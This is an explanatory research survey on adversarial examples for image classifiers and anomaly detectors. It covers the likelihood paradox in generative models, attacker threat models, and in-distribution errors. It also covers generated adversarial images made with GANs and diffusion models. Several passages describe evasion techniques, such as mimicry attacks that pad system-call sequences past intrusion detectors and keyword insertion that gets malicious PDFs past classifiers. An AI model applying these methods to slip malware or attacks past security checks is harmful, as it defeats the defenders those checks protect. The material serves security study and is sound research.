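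### What generative models do with unfamiliar images

The 2018 experiments showed that this happens in practice. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. They measured likelihood, the density that the model assigns to an image, in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photos and 2.39 for house numbers. Across 3,072 dimensions, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits, so the density the model assigned to a typical house number was around 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photo.

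Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, as did Glow when trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The pattern did not hold for a model trained on house numbers, which gave them a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photos. The CIFAR-10 model gave house numbers a high likelihood but never generated images that looked like them.

The problem persists in newer models. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tested continuous normalising flows, which turn Gaussian noise into images by reversible steps. The table gives the chance that each test ranks a random foreign image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5.

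| Training images | Foreign images | Low likelihood | Atypical likelihood | New noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| Animals and vehicles | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The new test runs the flow backwards to turn an image into 3,072 noise values. If the image is familiar, those values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the test checks the shape of their distribution and any correlations between them. It would catch the point whose values are all 1. But it raised false alarms for some CIFAR-10 photos with large plain backgrounds, and it separated faces from animals and vehicles only modestly better than chance. None of these foreign images came from an attacker trying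 to pass the test.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the paradox. According to Bomatter and colleagues, some blame the difference between high density and typicality, others inaccurate models, and others simple visual features that dominate the likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) treats the paradox as an open problem and criticises earlier corrections for reducing a model's output to one or a few numbers.

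Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. To tell whether an input is foreign, a detector needs to compare how likely it is under the familiar and foreign distributions, and the familiar density gives only the first of these. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points 1 and −1 have the same density under the familiar curve, but 1 is equally likely under both curves, while −1 is about 55 times as likely under the familiar one. A defender who doesn't know what the foreign inputs will look like cannot make this comparison.

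Detectors that rely on a classifier's own confidence also have this problem. Li and colleagues tested such detectors with 14 image classifiers. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of foreign images on average.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues start from what an attacker can do, not from the data distribution. They describe five "action spaces", each a set of inputs an attacker may submit.

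| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, changed so slightly that people cannot tell it from the original | A driver who subtly alters a licence plate (proposed by others, but unconvincing) |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Someone who illegally streams a boxing match |
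| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems real to people | Someone who hides a voice command in a television advert |
| Content-constrained input | Any input with the required content or function | A spammer or malware author |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone |

An illegal streamer has to get past a system that scans for copyrighted video. The streamer has to show the particular match viewers want to watch, but they will put up with a visibly cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Someone who posts compromising photos of a particular person faces a similar limit, because that person must stay recognisable.

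The voice-command attacker can create the recording from scratch, but it must not alarm anyone who hears it. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that this example assumes somebody is listening and the assistant does not confirm the command out loud. If nobody is there, the attacker can play any noise that works. Similarly, someone trying to get past face recognition needs a believable disguise if guards are watching, but can otherwise wear anything.

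A spammer needs an email that delivers an advertisement, and a malware author needs a program that still does damage. Neither has to start from an existing example, and the program doesn't have to look normal to a person. The phone thief has even more freedom, because nobody else needs to see what the thief holds up to the camera.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing real case in which the changed input had to be indistinguishable from the original. Other researchers had suggested altering a licence plate to fool traffic cameras but not the police. But a person may review the camera's photo, and a driver can challenge a wrong ticket, so a misread plate would achieve little. A spray that overexposes the plate in photos would also defeat a human reviewer. Attackers may prefer subtle changes because they are harder to notice, but they can usually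 use obvious ones instead.

The first action space is closest to a norm-bounded attack, although norms only roughly match what people notice. The next three mostly correspond to unrestricted attacks, and the last is an unconstrained attack. None of the five requires an input to match the data distribution. The "non-suspicious" space comes closest, but it depends on whether people would accept an input, not on how often such inputs occur.

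A test with handwritten digits showed how much these differences matter. Mądry and colleagues had trained a classifier to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digit and the pixels around it alone, and the classifier failed on every image. They also drew a line at a random angle across each image, without using any knowledge of the model, and typically needed six tries to find an error. A person could still read the digits in both cases, but such images would be rare in a collection of clean handwriting.

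### Labels and everyday errors

One argument for requiring attacks to match the data distribution is that this keeps the true label meaningful. The argument is convincing when the distribution defines the label, as in the definition by Stutz and colleagues, which assigns no label to inputs with zero probability. It is weaker when the label has another source. For example, a video of a boxing match is still copyrighted after it is cropped, and a malicious program is still malicious however unusual its code is.

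Another argument is that errors within the distribution are more likely to affect ordinary users. A classifier that fails on a normal-looking photo may fail on similar photos without any attacker, so attacks that stay within the distribution are useful for testing reliability (the next section covers how often these errors occur). Gilmer and colleagues point out that many defences against small perturbations increase the ordinary test error, which makes the classifier easier to fool with a test set attack even as it becomes harder to fool with adversarial noise.

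But an attack can find an error without showing how often users would encounter it, and a test set attack needs only one error. Ian Goodfellow, in an alternative view he added to the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, argues that the share of input space containing errors is therefore usually a poor guide to security, and that it matters more whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it against other models.

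A deployed classifier may receive both ordinary and adversarial inputs, and the best model depends on the proportion of each. Goodfellow compares an undefended image classifier with one that makes more mistakes on clean photos but fewer on norm-bounded attacks. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defended model is better only if attacks make up at least about 7.1% of the inputs. That threshold is for one particular attack, and a stronger one would change it.

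### Mimicry and the density term

An attacker's strongest practical reason to match the data distribution is to evade a detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) describes how defenders have used generative models to screen out adversarial examples. To get past such a screen, an attacker needs inputs that it classifies as normal. Computer security researchers studied how attackers evade detectors long before the term "adversarial example" existed.

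Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined software designed to detect hacked programs. A running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data. A detector called pH recorded every sequence of six consecutive calls that a program made during normal use. It later treated any unfamiliar sequence as a sign of an attack.

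In a mimicry attack, the attacker finds a sequence of system calls that does the intended damage but contains only runs of calls familiar to the detector. If A is the set of sequences that the detector accepts and M is the set that achieves the attacker's goal, the attack is possible exactly when A ∩ M is not empty. The attacker can enlarge M by padding sequences with calls that have no effect, such as opening a file that does not exist. Almost every system call can be used this way.

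Wagner and Soto tried to disguise an existing attack on a file server as normal behaviour. Their search program found no way to do this, because three of the attack's system calls never appeared when the server ran normally. They removed those calls and changed the attack's goal to adding a secret administrator account. The new version needed only eight calls, which the program hid in a sequence of more than a hundred. They did not build a working attack, but a separate checker found no unfamiliar runs of calls in the sequence.

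Wagner and Soto stress that an attacker can use sequences of system calls that no normal run of the program could produce, if the detector accepts them. Most detectors of the time also ignored the details of each call, so opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file. A mimicry attack therefore only has to match what the detector measures, which can be much less than the full data distribution.

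Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, added a similar idea to gradient attacks. Their classifier computes a score g(x), and labels x malicious if the score is positive and legitimate if it is negative. The attacker starts with a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the x that minimises

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

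Here ĝ is the attacker's estimate of the score, and d_max limits the distance from the original. The sum runs over n examples xᵢ that the classifier labels legitimate. The function k is large when x is close to an example and shrinks as the distance grows, so the sum estimates the density of legitimate inputs around x. The weight λ controls how strongly the attacker favours dense regions, and h controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. If λ is 0, the attacker optimises only the score.

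The team's test on PDF files used k = e^(−distance/h), with h = 10. The distance between two files was the total difference in how often certain keywords appeared in them. A legitimate file 10 keywords away therefore contributed about 0.37 to the sum, while one 50 keywords away contributed less than 0.01.

The density term pulls the search towards regions full of legitimate examples, where the attacker's estimate of the classifier's score is more reliable and the real score is more likely to be negative. Training does little to constrain the classifier's output in regions without data, so the estimate may be wrong there, or the score may be almost flat, leaving a gradient attack with no direction to follow. The term was not meant to fool a separate detector.

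One attack altered an image of a handwritten 3 to make a linear classifier label it as a 7. Without the density term, the altered image fooled the classifier but looked only slightly like a 7, whereas with the term it became a visible mixture of the two digits.

The PDF test used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing content might break the file. Without the density term, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear classifier. Matching the distribution with the density term made this attack less effective, because the search took a less direct route. Against neural networks, the term helped considerably, because the score was so flat that many attacks without it could hardly start.

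Biggio and colleagues also saw a possible defence in a classifier that accepts only inputs closely resembling known legitimate ones. The attacker must then imitate legitimate inputs, which may be impossible for a file that has to contain a working exploit. In Wagner and Soto's terms, this defence shrinks A until it no longer overlaps with M. However, the classifier will probably reject more legitimate files too.

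### Who moves first?

One argument against requiring attacks to match the data distribution is that the distribution can change. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any fixed method of producing attacks has its own distribution. A defender who can collect enough examples of these attacks can add them to the training set, which makes them part of the training distribution. The same input, with the same true label, may therefore be outside the distribution before the defender adds the examples and inside it afterward.

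This favours the defender if the attacker moves first. Goodfellow gives the example of CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from bots. Here the website's designers are the attackers, because they are trying to fool a classifier. They have to publish their distortions before anyone trains a model to read them, and text CAPTCHAs have been broken since 2013.

If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished classifier and design inputs for it. Retraining changes the gradients, and therefore the inputs that a gradient attack produces, so the defender may learn little about the next attack from examples of the old one. Several early detectors recognised the statistical traces of known attacks, but Carlini and Wagner broke many of these detectors by adapting their attacks to them. Goodfellow considers this order of moves the main reason that adversarial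 examples remain an unsolved problem.

Spam filter designers noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling suspicious words, and built a filter that could handle the misspellings. Gilmer and colleagues consider this good security work because it addressed something spammers were really doing, even though the filter could still be fooled in other ways. The spammers had no reason to make their emails resemble the filter's training data more closely than they needed to reach the inbox.

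## Do classifiers fail on inputs from their own training distribution?

An attack that has to stay within the data distribution can succeed only if the classifier makes mistakes there. Even if a classifier has 99% test accuracy, nearly all the inputs it gets right can be close to one it gets wrong when the input space has thousands of dimensions.

### How 1% of inputs can be close to the rest

In the Gaussian distribution from the previous section, an input consists of n independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A classifier that mislabels exactly the inputs whose first number is above 2.33 has an error rate of 1%. Those inputs form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. An attacker can turn a correctly classified input into an error by raising its first number to just over 2.33. The first number averages 0, so the average distance to an error is about 2.33.

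If n is 1, an average distance of 2.33 to an error is large, because a typical input is only about 1 from the centre. If n is 3,072, as for a small colour image, the average distance to an error is still 2.33, but a typical input is about 55.4 from the centre, so a move of 2.33 is only about 4% of its length. Two random inputs are about 78 apart. A move twice as large, 4.66, is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs.

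The attacker in this example makes a large change to one number. If the classifier instead made errors whenever the sum of all 3,072 numbers was unusually high, the attacker could spread a change of the same size evenly across them, changing each by only 0.04.

Among all regions that hold 1% of this distribution, a half-space has the greatest average distance from a random input, so no other arrangement of the errors would help the defender. Errors scattered in small pockets would be closer on average. Higher accuracy increases the distance slowly. If the classifier's error rate falls by a factor of 10,000, from one in a hundred to one in a million, the boundary of the half-space moves from 2.33 to 4.75, and the attacker has to go about twice as far.

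### Errors on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for this effect in trained networks. They introduced the task that Jacobsen and colleagues later used, in which a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500-dimensional space and have radii of 1 and 1.3. Every point on a sphere is equally likely, so no test of density or typicality could identify a misclassified point as unusual.

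The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran projected gradient descent from random points, rescaling each point to its original length after every step so that it returned to its sphere and kept its true label. This attack found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

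The attack found no errors on networks trained in fewer than 100 dimensions, though a failed attack does not prove there were none. In 100 dimensions, the average distance was about 0.7.

The paper also proves a limit that holds for any classifier. If μ is the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

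where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that cuts off a share μ of the bell curve, or 2.33 for 1%. The formula resembles the Gaussian case because a single coordinate of a random point on the sphere follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. Errors are farthest from other points when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap that holds 1% of the sphere reaches down to a height of only 0.10 above the equator, and nearly all points are close to the equator.

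The team compared this limit with 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the limit. But the limit explains less for the most accurate networks. A perfect classifier would have no nearby errors, and at an error rate of one in 10 million the limit allows an average distance of about 0.23, so the first network's accuracy did not force its errors to be as close as 0.18.

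A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. It computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

where the z values are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum is above 1. It is perfect only if every α is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 α values were outside this range, but Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. For a random point on the inner sphere, each z² is small and the sum is close to the average α, so values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can undo the cancellation by moving the point towards a coordinate whose α is too high. At the extreme, if one α is 1.2 and the point lies entirely along that coordinate, the sum is 1.2 and the network wrongly answers "outer".

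These errors are avoidable. The same network made no errors after training on 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another solution that uses only the distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so linking points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 connects the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated. Moving a point slightly does not change its links.

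Ordinary training does not reliably find such solutions, because it lowers the average loss. Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with correct α values but with confidences that training could still improve. After 1,000 steps of further training, the average loss was lower, but the attack could find errors again.

The evidence suggests that the same geometry explains at most part of why image classifiers are fragile. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and an error region placed along the direction of greatest variation can be far from most digits. The team constructed such a region for MNIST. It contained 1% of the images, and its average distance from the images was 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than an error rate of that size requires. *From Approximation to Emergence*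 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### A search through camera angles and lights

To test inputs more realistic than points on a sphere, researchers need images whose distribution they know exactly, which computer graphics can provide. In *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) trained networks on about 0.5 million rendered images, then searched for errors within the parameter ranges used to render those images.

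The preprint *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) describes images rendered from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. The team chose 11 categories with 40 models each and rendered every model 1,000 times. Ten numbers set the camera's position, the point it faced, its rotation and its field of view. Each scene also had one to four lights, with 11 numbers for each. The team drew all these numbers at random from fixed ranges. Every object had the same plain material and every scene had the same background, so a network could not learn, for example, that boats usually appear against a blue background. The true label of each image was the category of its 3D model.

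The search, called CMA-Search, starts from an image that the network labels correctly. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw several new camera settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution around the current ones.
2. Render an image for each setting and run the network on it.
3. Stop if the network mislabels any of the images.
4. Otherwise, shift and reshape the distribution towards the settings that came closest to causing an error.

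The search stops after 15 rounds if it has found nothing. It stays within the ranges used for training and doesn't need gradients. Gradient attacks worked poorly here because the camera has so few parameters to adjust.

The table gives the results for seven networks. The first four are convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring pixels. The last three are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them all with one another. Each success rate comes from ten runs of 20 starting images. The changes are averages, given as a share of the setting's full range.

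| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Camera: success | Camera: change | Lighting: success | Lighting: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
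| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

For the first network, the search found an error from 71% of starting images by moving the camera, with an average change of 1.83% in its position. It succeeded in 42% of cases by changing the lights, with an average change of 6.52%. Both success rates are in the published paper's abstract, while the averages are from the preprint. The paper's first version, *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (2021), reported a 33% success rate for lighting.

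An earlier study, *Strike With a Pose* (Alcorn, 2019), had found even more failures. It rotated and moved 3D objects and reported that networks mislabelled 97% of the possible poses. But those networks had learned from ordinary photographs, which rarely show objects from such angles, so most of the poses were outside the training distribution. This doesn't explain the failures on the later study's rendered images, because its training set covered every angle evenly.

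### How much does low accuracy explain?

All seven networks were fairly inaccurate, with ordinary accuracy between 58% and 82%. If a network mislabels a quarter of all images, five images chosen at random will include at least one error 76% of the time. CMA-Search tests several images in each of up to 15 rounds. The calculation is only a rough guide, because nearby views look alike and their errors are not independent. Still, a success rate of 71% is much less surprising for such a network than for one with 99% accuracy.

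The table gives similar evidence. Camera changes succeeded most often against the three transformers, which had the lowest accuracy, and least often against the most accurate network. Trying an equal number of random nearby views would show how much the search itself adds to the success rate.

Madan and colleagues plotted the errors by camera position, direction, rotation and field of view, and found no clear pattern. The errors were mixed in among correct answers, often a tiny camera movement away. Someone using such a network therefore could not avoid the errors by avoiding awkward views, such as upside-down objects, which people also find harder to recognise.

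The preprint also includes a test in which low accuracy can't explain the errors. Each input is a list of numbers, all drawn from between −10 and 10 for one class and from between 20 and 40 for the other. The task is extremely easy, and networks with enough training data to learn it scored above 99% on new points. Yet unless the training set was very large, CMA-Search could start from almost any correctly classified point and, within 1,500 rounds, find a misclassified one in the same class's range.

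The likely reason is that random points leave much of each range empty. The average of 100 random numbers between −10 and 10 is almost always between −2 and 2. The training data almost never includes a point whose numbers are all close to 10, so training doesn't fix the exact position of the boundary there. The search can still reach that corner. The researchers plotted the errors and found them in a continuous band near the edge of the class rather than in isolated spikes throughout it.

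More data eventually helped, but going from 20 to 100 dimensions multiplied the training points needed for robustness by almost 100. In 500 dimensions, 10 million points were not enough. Robustness also depended on the random starting parameters. One network trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions was robust, but when the team retrained it with different starting parameters, the search succeeded from 99% of points. With the original starting parameters and new training data, it succeeded from only 8%.

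Retraining on the errors did not help. The researchers added 20,000 of them to 100,000 training points in 100 dimensions, and the search still found errors every time. They reason that these errors were already part of the distribution, so adding them did little more than slightly enlarge the training set. This explanation seems incomplete because the added points came from regions that random sampling misses, and 20,000 may have been too few to cover those regions. The test used only this numerical data, so it does not show that retraining would fail for the rendered images.

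The published paper also reports failures on ImageNet and Co3D, two collections of real images. According to the preprint, the researchers used a separate model to estimate how each ImageNet photo would look from a slightly different position. They acknowledge that the resulting images may fall outside ImageNet's distribution.

### Do ordinary attacks leave the manifold?

These searches show that classifiers make errors on inputs from their training distribution, but not that ordinary adversarial noise produces errors of this kind. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, adversarial examples fool a classifier because the noise moves an image off the data manifold, into a region where the classifier was not trained.

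Stutz and colleagues tested the hypothesis by measuring how far attacked images were from the manifold. They used the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For each attacked image, they kept the letter and font fixed, searched for the combination of these changes that best reproduced the image, and took the remaining difference as the distance to the manifold. No such program exists for handwritten characters, so they laid a flat surface through the original image's 50 nearest neighbours and measured the attacked image's distance from it.

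In both cases, the adversarial image's distance from the manifold was almost the same as the size of the adversarial change. For the fonts, the closest point on the manifold was nearly always the original letter. The noise therefore moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold, without shifting or rotating the letter. The flat surface only roughly approximates the manifold of real handwriting, but the result was the same for the fonts, where the true manifold was used.

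The team then attacked along the manifold by changing the image generator's inputs rather than the pixels, which produced letters with a different slant or position. For handwriting they used a learned generator, and typical changes thickened a stroke or removed the tail of an 8. These attacks succeeded, though less easily than ordinary ones.

In an experiment with networks trained on between 250 and 40,000 images, networks trained on more images had lower test error, and on-manifold attacks against them succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also lowered the test error, especially when there were few training images. The relationship between test error and the success of on-manifold attacks was weaker for pictures of clothing, probably because the generator's images were less realistic.

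Stutz and colleagues concluded that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as generalisation, meaning good performance on new inputs from the distribution. In their experiments the two improved together. But test error measures how often the classifier gets a random input wrong, while an attack looks for the worst input nearby, and the spheres show that attacks can succeed even when test error is low. A low test error is therefore evidence of robustness within the distribution, but it doesn't guarantee it.

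*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) repeated the comparison with a network trained on almost unlimited data. The network has to decide whether a curve in an image crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of 1,200 numbers and computes the correct label, so Kindermans and Staats could recompute the label after every change. The classes in this dataset meet, whereas Stutz and colleagues had given each class a separate manifold. A curve can therefore be very close to crossing itself, and its distance from that point measures how hard the image is to classify.

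The network was trained on 66 million images and classified 98.75% of new images correctly. Most of its mistakes were on hard images, with 53% of them within the smallest measured distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all images. The table shows its accuracy under attack.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | None | 98.75% |
| Clean images | Best attack along the manifold | 94.8% |
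| Clean images | Changes to pixels, L₂ size 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Images with random noise | Changes to pixels, L₂ size 0.15 | 92.84% |

The pixel changes were very hard to see and worked on both easy and hard images, while the attack along the manifold worked mainly on images that people would also find difficult. Stronger manifold attacks were not more effective, because large changes to a curve often changed the true label or made the picture easier to read.

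This is good evidence for the off-manifold hypothesis, at least on a task with clean labels and plenty of data. It also suggests that the high success rates for rendered objects are due in large part to limited training data. The rendered dataset had about 0.5 million images, and the curve dataset had more than 100 times as many. When Kindermans and Staats trained on only about 33,000 curves, accuracy fell to 89.35%. However, even for their best network, the attack along the manifold raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%, about a fourfold increase, without leaving the distribution.

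The researchers tested the hypothesis further by adding random noise to the training images, which spread the data into the space around the manifold. The attacked images were then inside the region that the training data surrounded, and the error rate under the pixel attack fell from 87% to 7%.

But whether those attacked images now belong to the data distribution depends on the test. The training noise almost always had a length of about 4.8, while the adversarial change had a length of 0.15. An image with so little noise would pass a test for high density but fail one for typicality. Adversarial changes also caused many more errors than random noise of the same length, so the direction of the change still mattered.

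Noise training was a weaker defence on larger images. When the researchers doubled the resolution in each direction, they also doubled the size of the attack to keep the change per pixel the same, and the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52%. Attacks along the manifold became even less effective, and the best one left accuracy at 98.62%. Earlier experiments with noise training on real photographs had produced much smaller gains. Kindermans and Staats expected networks trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet to still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

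### Photographs chosen because a model failed

Classifiers also misclassify ordinary photographs that no attacker has altered. The best-known collection of these natural adversarial examples is ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photos that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2019. They downloaded photos of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, discarded every photo that a ResNet-50 network labelled correctly, and picked clear pictures from the rest by hand. Each photo's true label is the category that people confirmed. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used in the selection, labelled about 2% of the photos correctly. By 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on captioned images from the web, scored about 77%.

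DenseNet-121 can score 2% on these selected photos and still do much better on everyday photos. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on 100,000 random photos, and a researcher keeps only the 10,000 it gets wrong. The classifier's accuracy on those 10,000 is 0%. A second classifier that is also 90% accurate on the full set would score about 90% on them if its errors were independent of the first classifier's, and 0% if it made exactly the same errors. Its score on the selected photos therefore depends heavily on how much the two classifiers' errors overlap.

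DenseNet-121's low score shows that different networks of that period shared many weaknesses, which helps an attacker who can't examine the target system. CLIP's higher score shows that much of this weakness was specific to those networks and not to the photos. Neither score measures how often an ordinary user would see errors. Measuring that would require a random sample, collected without first checking any model's answers.

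It is also unclear whether all of these photos belong to the networks' training distribution. They are real and unedited, unlike the imitations that Song, Go and Jung make in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) by changing the background, weather or materials in a photo. But Hendrycks and colleagues collected them separately from ImageNet and kept only the ones that ResNet-50 misclassified. Each photo might plausibly have appeared in the original test set, but a random sample from that set would almost never look like ImageNet-A as a whole.

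## How are realistic adversarial inputs made, and do people accept them as real?

Hendrycks and colleagues had to search existing photographs for ones that a classifier gets wrong. An attacker with an image generator can instead make new images, by choosing what the image should show and then steering the generator towards a version that the classifier mislabels.

A generative model learns from a collection of examples to produce new ones like them. Most image generators turn a list of random numbers into a picture, and different numbers give different pictures. A class-conditional generator also takes a label, so a user can ask for the digit 7 or a mushroom. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes each picture in a single pass, and a second network is trained to tell these pictures from real ones. The first is trained to make pictures that the second classifies as real.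 "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks. A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise that developers have added to real images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

### Searching a GAN for mistakes

Song and colleagues used a class-conditional GAN in 2018. Write g(z, y) for the picture that the generator makes from the random numbers z and the label y. To get a 3 that a classifier reads as an 8, the attacker keeps y at "3", draws a random starting point z⁰, and adjusts z to lower a loss with three terms:

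L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

- L₀ = −log f(target | g(z, y)), where f is the confidence of the classifier under attack. This term is small when the classifier is confident that the picture is an 8.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), where m is the number of values in z. This term penalises any value that moves more than ε from where it started. Without it, every search for a given digit might end at the same picture.
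- L₂ = −log c(y | g(z, y)), where c is a second classifier, trained together with the generator. This term is small when c still sees a 3.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. In one variant, the attacker also adds a little adversarial noise to the finished picture.

The search works for much the same reason that a faint perturbation does, since small changes to many values of z can add up. But changing z alters the slant or thickness of a stroke rather than individual pixels.

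Nothing guarantees that the generator drew the intended digit, so the team had crowd workers vote on what each picture showed. All the pictures in the first test fooled the classifier, and the success rate was the share that workers labelled as the intended digit. The test targeted two certified classifiers, with proofs that attacks limited to changes of 0.1 per pixel could succeed on at most 35.0% of digits for one and 5.8% for the other. The generated digits succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. The proofs still hold because they cover only small changes to existing images. The attack was weakest for the digit 1, where workers labelled only 48.3% and 57.3% of the pictures as a 1.

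The team then ran targeted attacks on classifiers trained to resist PGD and succeeded on 85.2% of handwritten digits, 84.2% of house numbers and 91.1% of faces that the classifier had to label male or female. PGD had succeeded 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time, but it was limited to small changes and could aim for any wrong label, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The attacks transferred modestly to other digit classifiers, which still labelled 77.1% to 95.1% of the pictures correctly, or 63.0% to 84.9% when the attacker added noise.

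People could usually tell the generated digits from real ones, but they spotted digits altered by PGD more often. Workers saw each generated digit next to a real one and had to pick out the fake, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right 76.8% of the time for digits made against one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other. When the team instead enlarged PGD's perturbations until PGD fooled the classifiers about as often as the generated digits did, workers found the fakes 92.9% and 87.6% of the time.

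Brown and colleagues independently used the name "unrestricted adversarial examples" in 2018 and launched a contest for them. Song and colleagues took this as a sign of growing interest in attacks beyond small perturbations.

### Adding the classifier's gradient to a diffusion model

GANs produce much less convincing pictures when they have to cover the thousand categories of ImageNet. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, therefore moved the attack to diffusion models. Generation starts with pure noise, x_T, and ends with a finished picture, x₀. At each step, the model uses the noisy image xₜ and the requested label y to produce a slightly cleaner image, xₜ₋₁. AdvDiff then adds a push towards the target class:

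x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p_f(target | xₜ₋₁)

Here p_f is the confidence of the classifier under attack, and the gradient gives the direction in which to change the image to raise that confidence. The number s sets the strength of this change, and σₜ² is the variance of the random noise that the diffusion model adds at that step. The attacker doesn't need to retrain the diffusion model.

The classifier wasn't trained on very noisy images, so the push has little effect in the early steps. To compensate, AdvDiff computes the gradient of the classifier's confidence in the target class at the finished picture, x₀, adds a multiple of it to the starting noise, x_T, and generates the picture again. For ImageNet, the researchers ran this cycle five times.

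AdvDiff fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 network 99.8% of the time and an adversarially trained one 92.4% of the time. A search through BigGAN, a large GAN, fooled them 96.8% and 81.5% of the time. AdvDiff's images also had a lower FID, 16.2 compared with 25.4. But attacking raised the FID by about 31% for both methods, so much of AdvDiff's FID advantage came from starting with a better generator.

Pictures made against ResNet-50 transferred poorly to other models, fooling Inception-v3 only 14.9% of the time and a transformer 17.8% of the time. An untargeted version of the attack raised these rates to 42.7% and 36.0%, but its FID was worse, at 22.8.

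This kind of success rate also counts pictures in which the generator has actually drawn the target class, so the classifier is right. Dai and colleagues recognised this problem and expected it to be worse for GANs. They found that about 10% of AdvDiff's handwritten digits had changed class, and Collins and colleagues cite this figure.

### A small perturbation inside a realistic picture

Another problem, which Collins and colleagues identified, is that this kind of guidance often produces something close to a norm-bounded adversarial example, even though the attack has no norm limit. The diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural images, while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards anything the classifier labels as the target. The easiest way to satisfy both is often to make an ordinary picture of the true class and add a nearly invisible perturbation.

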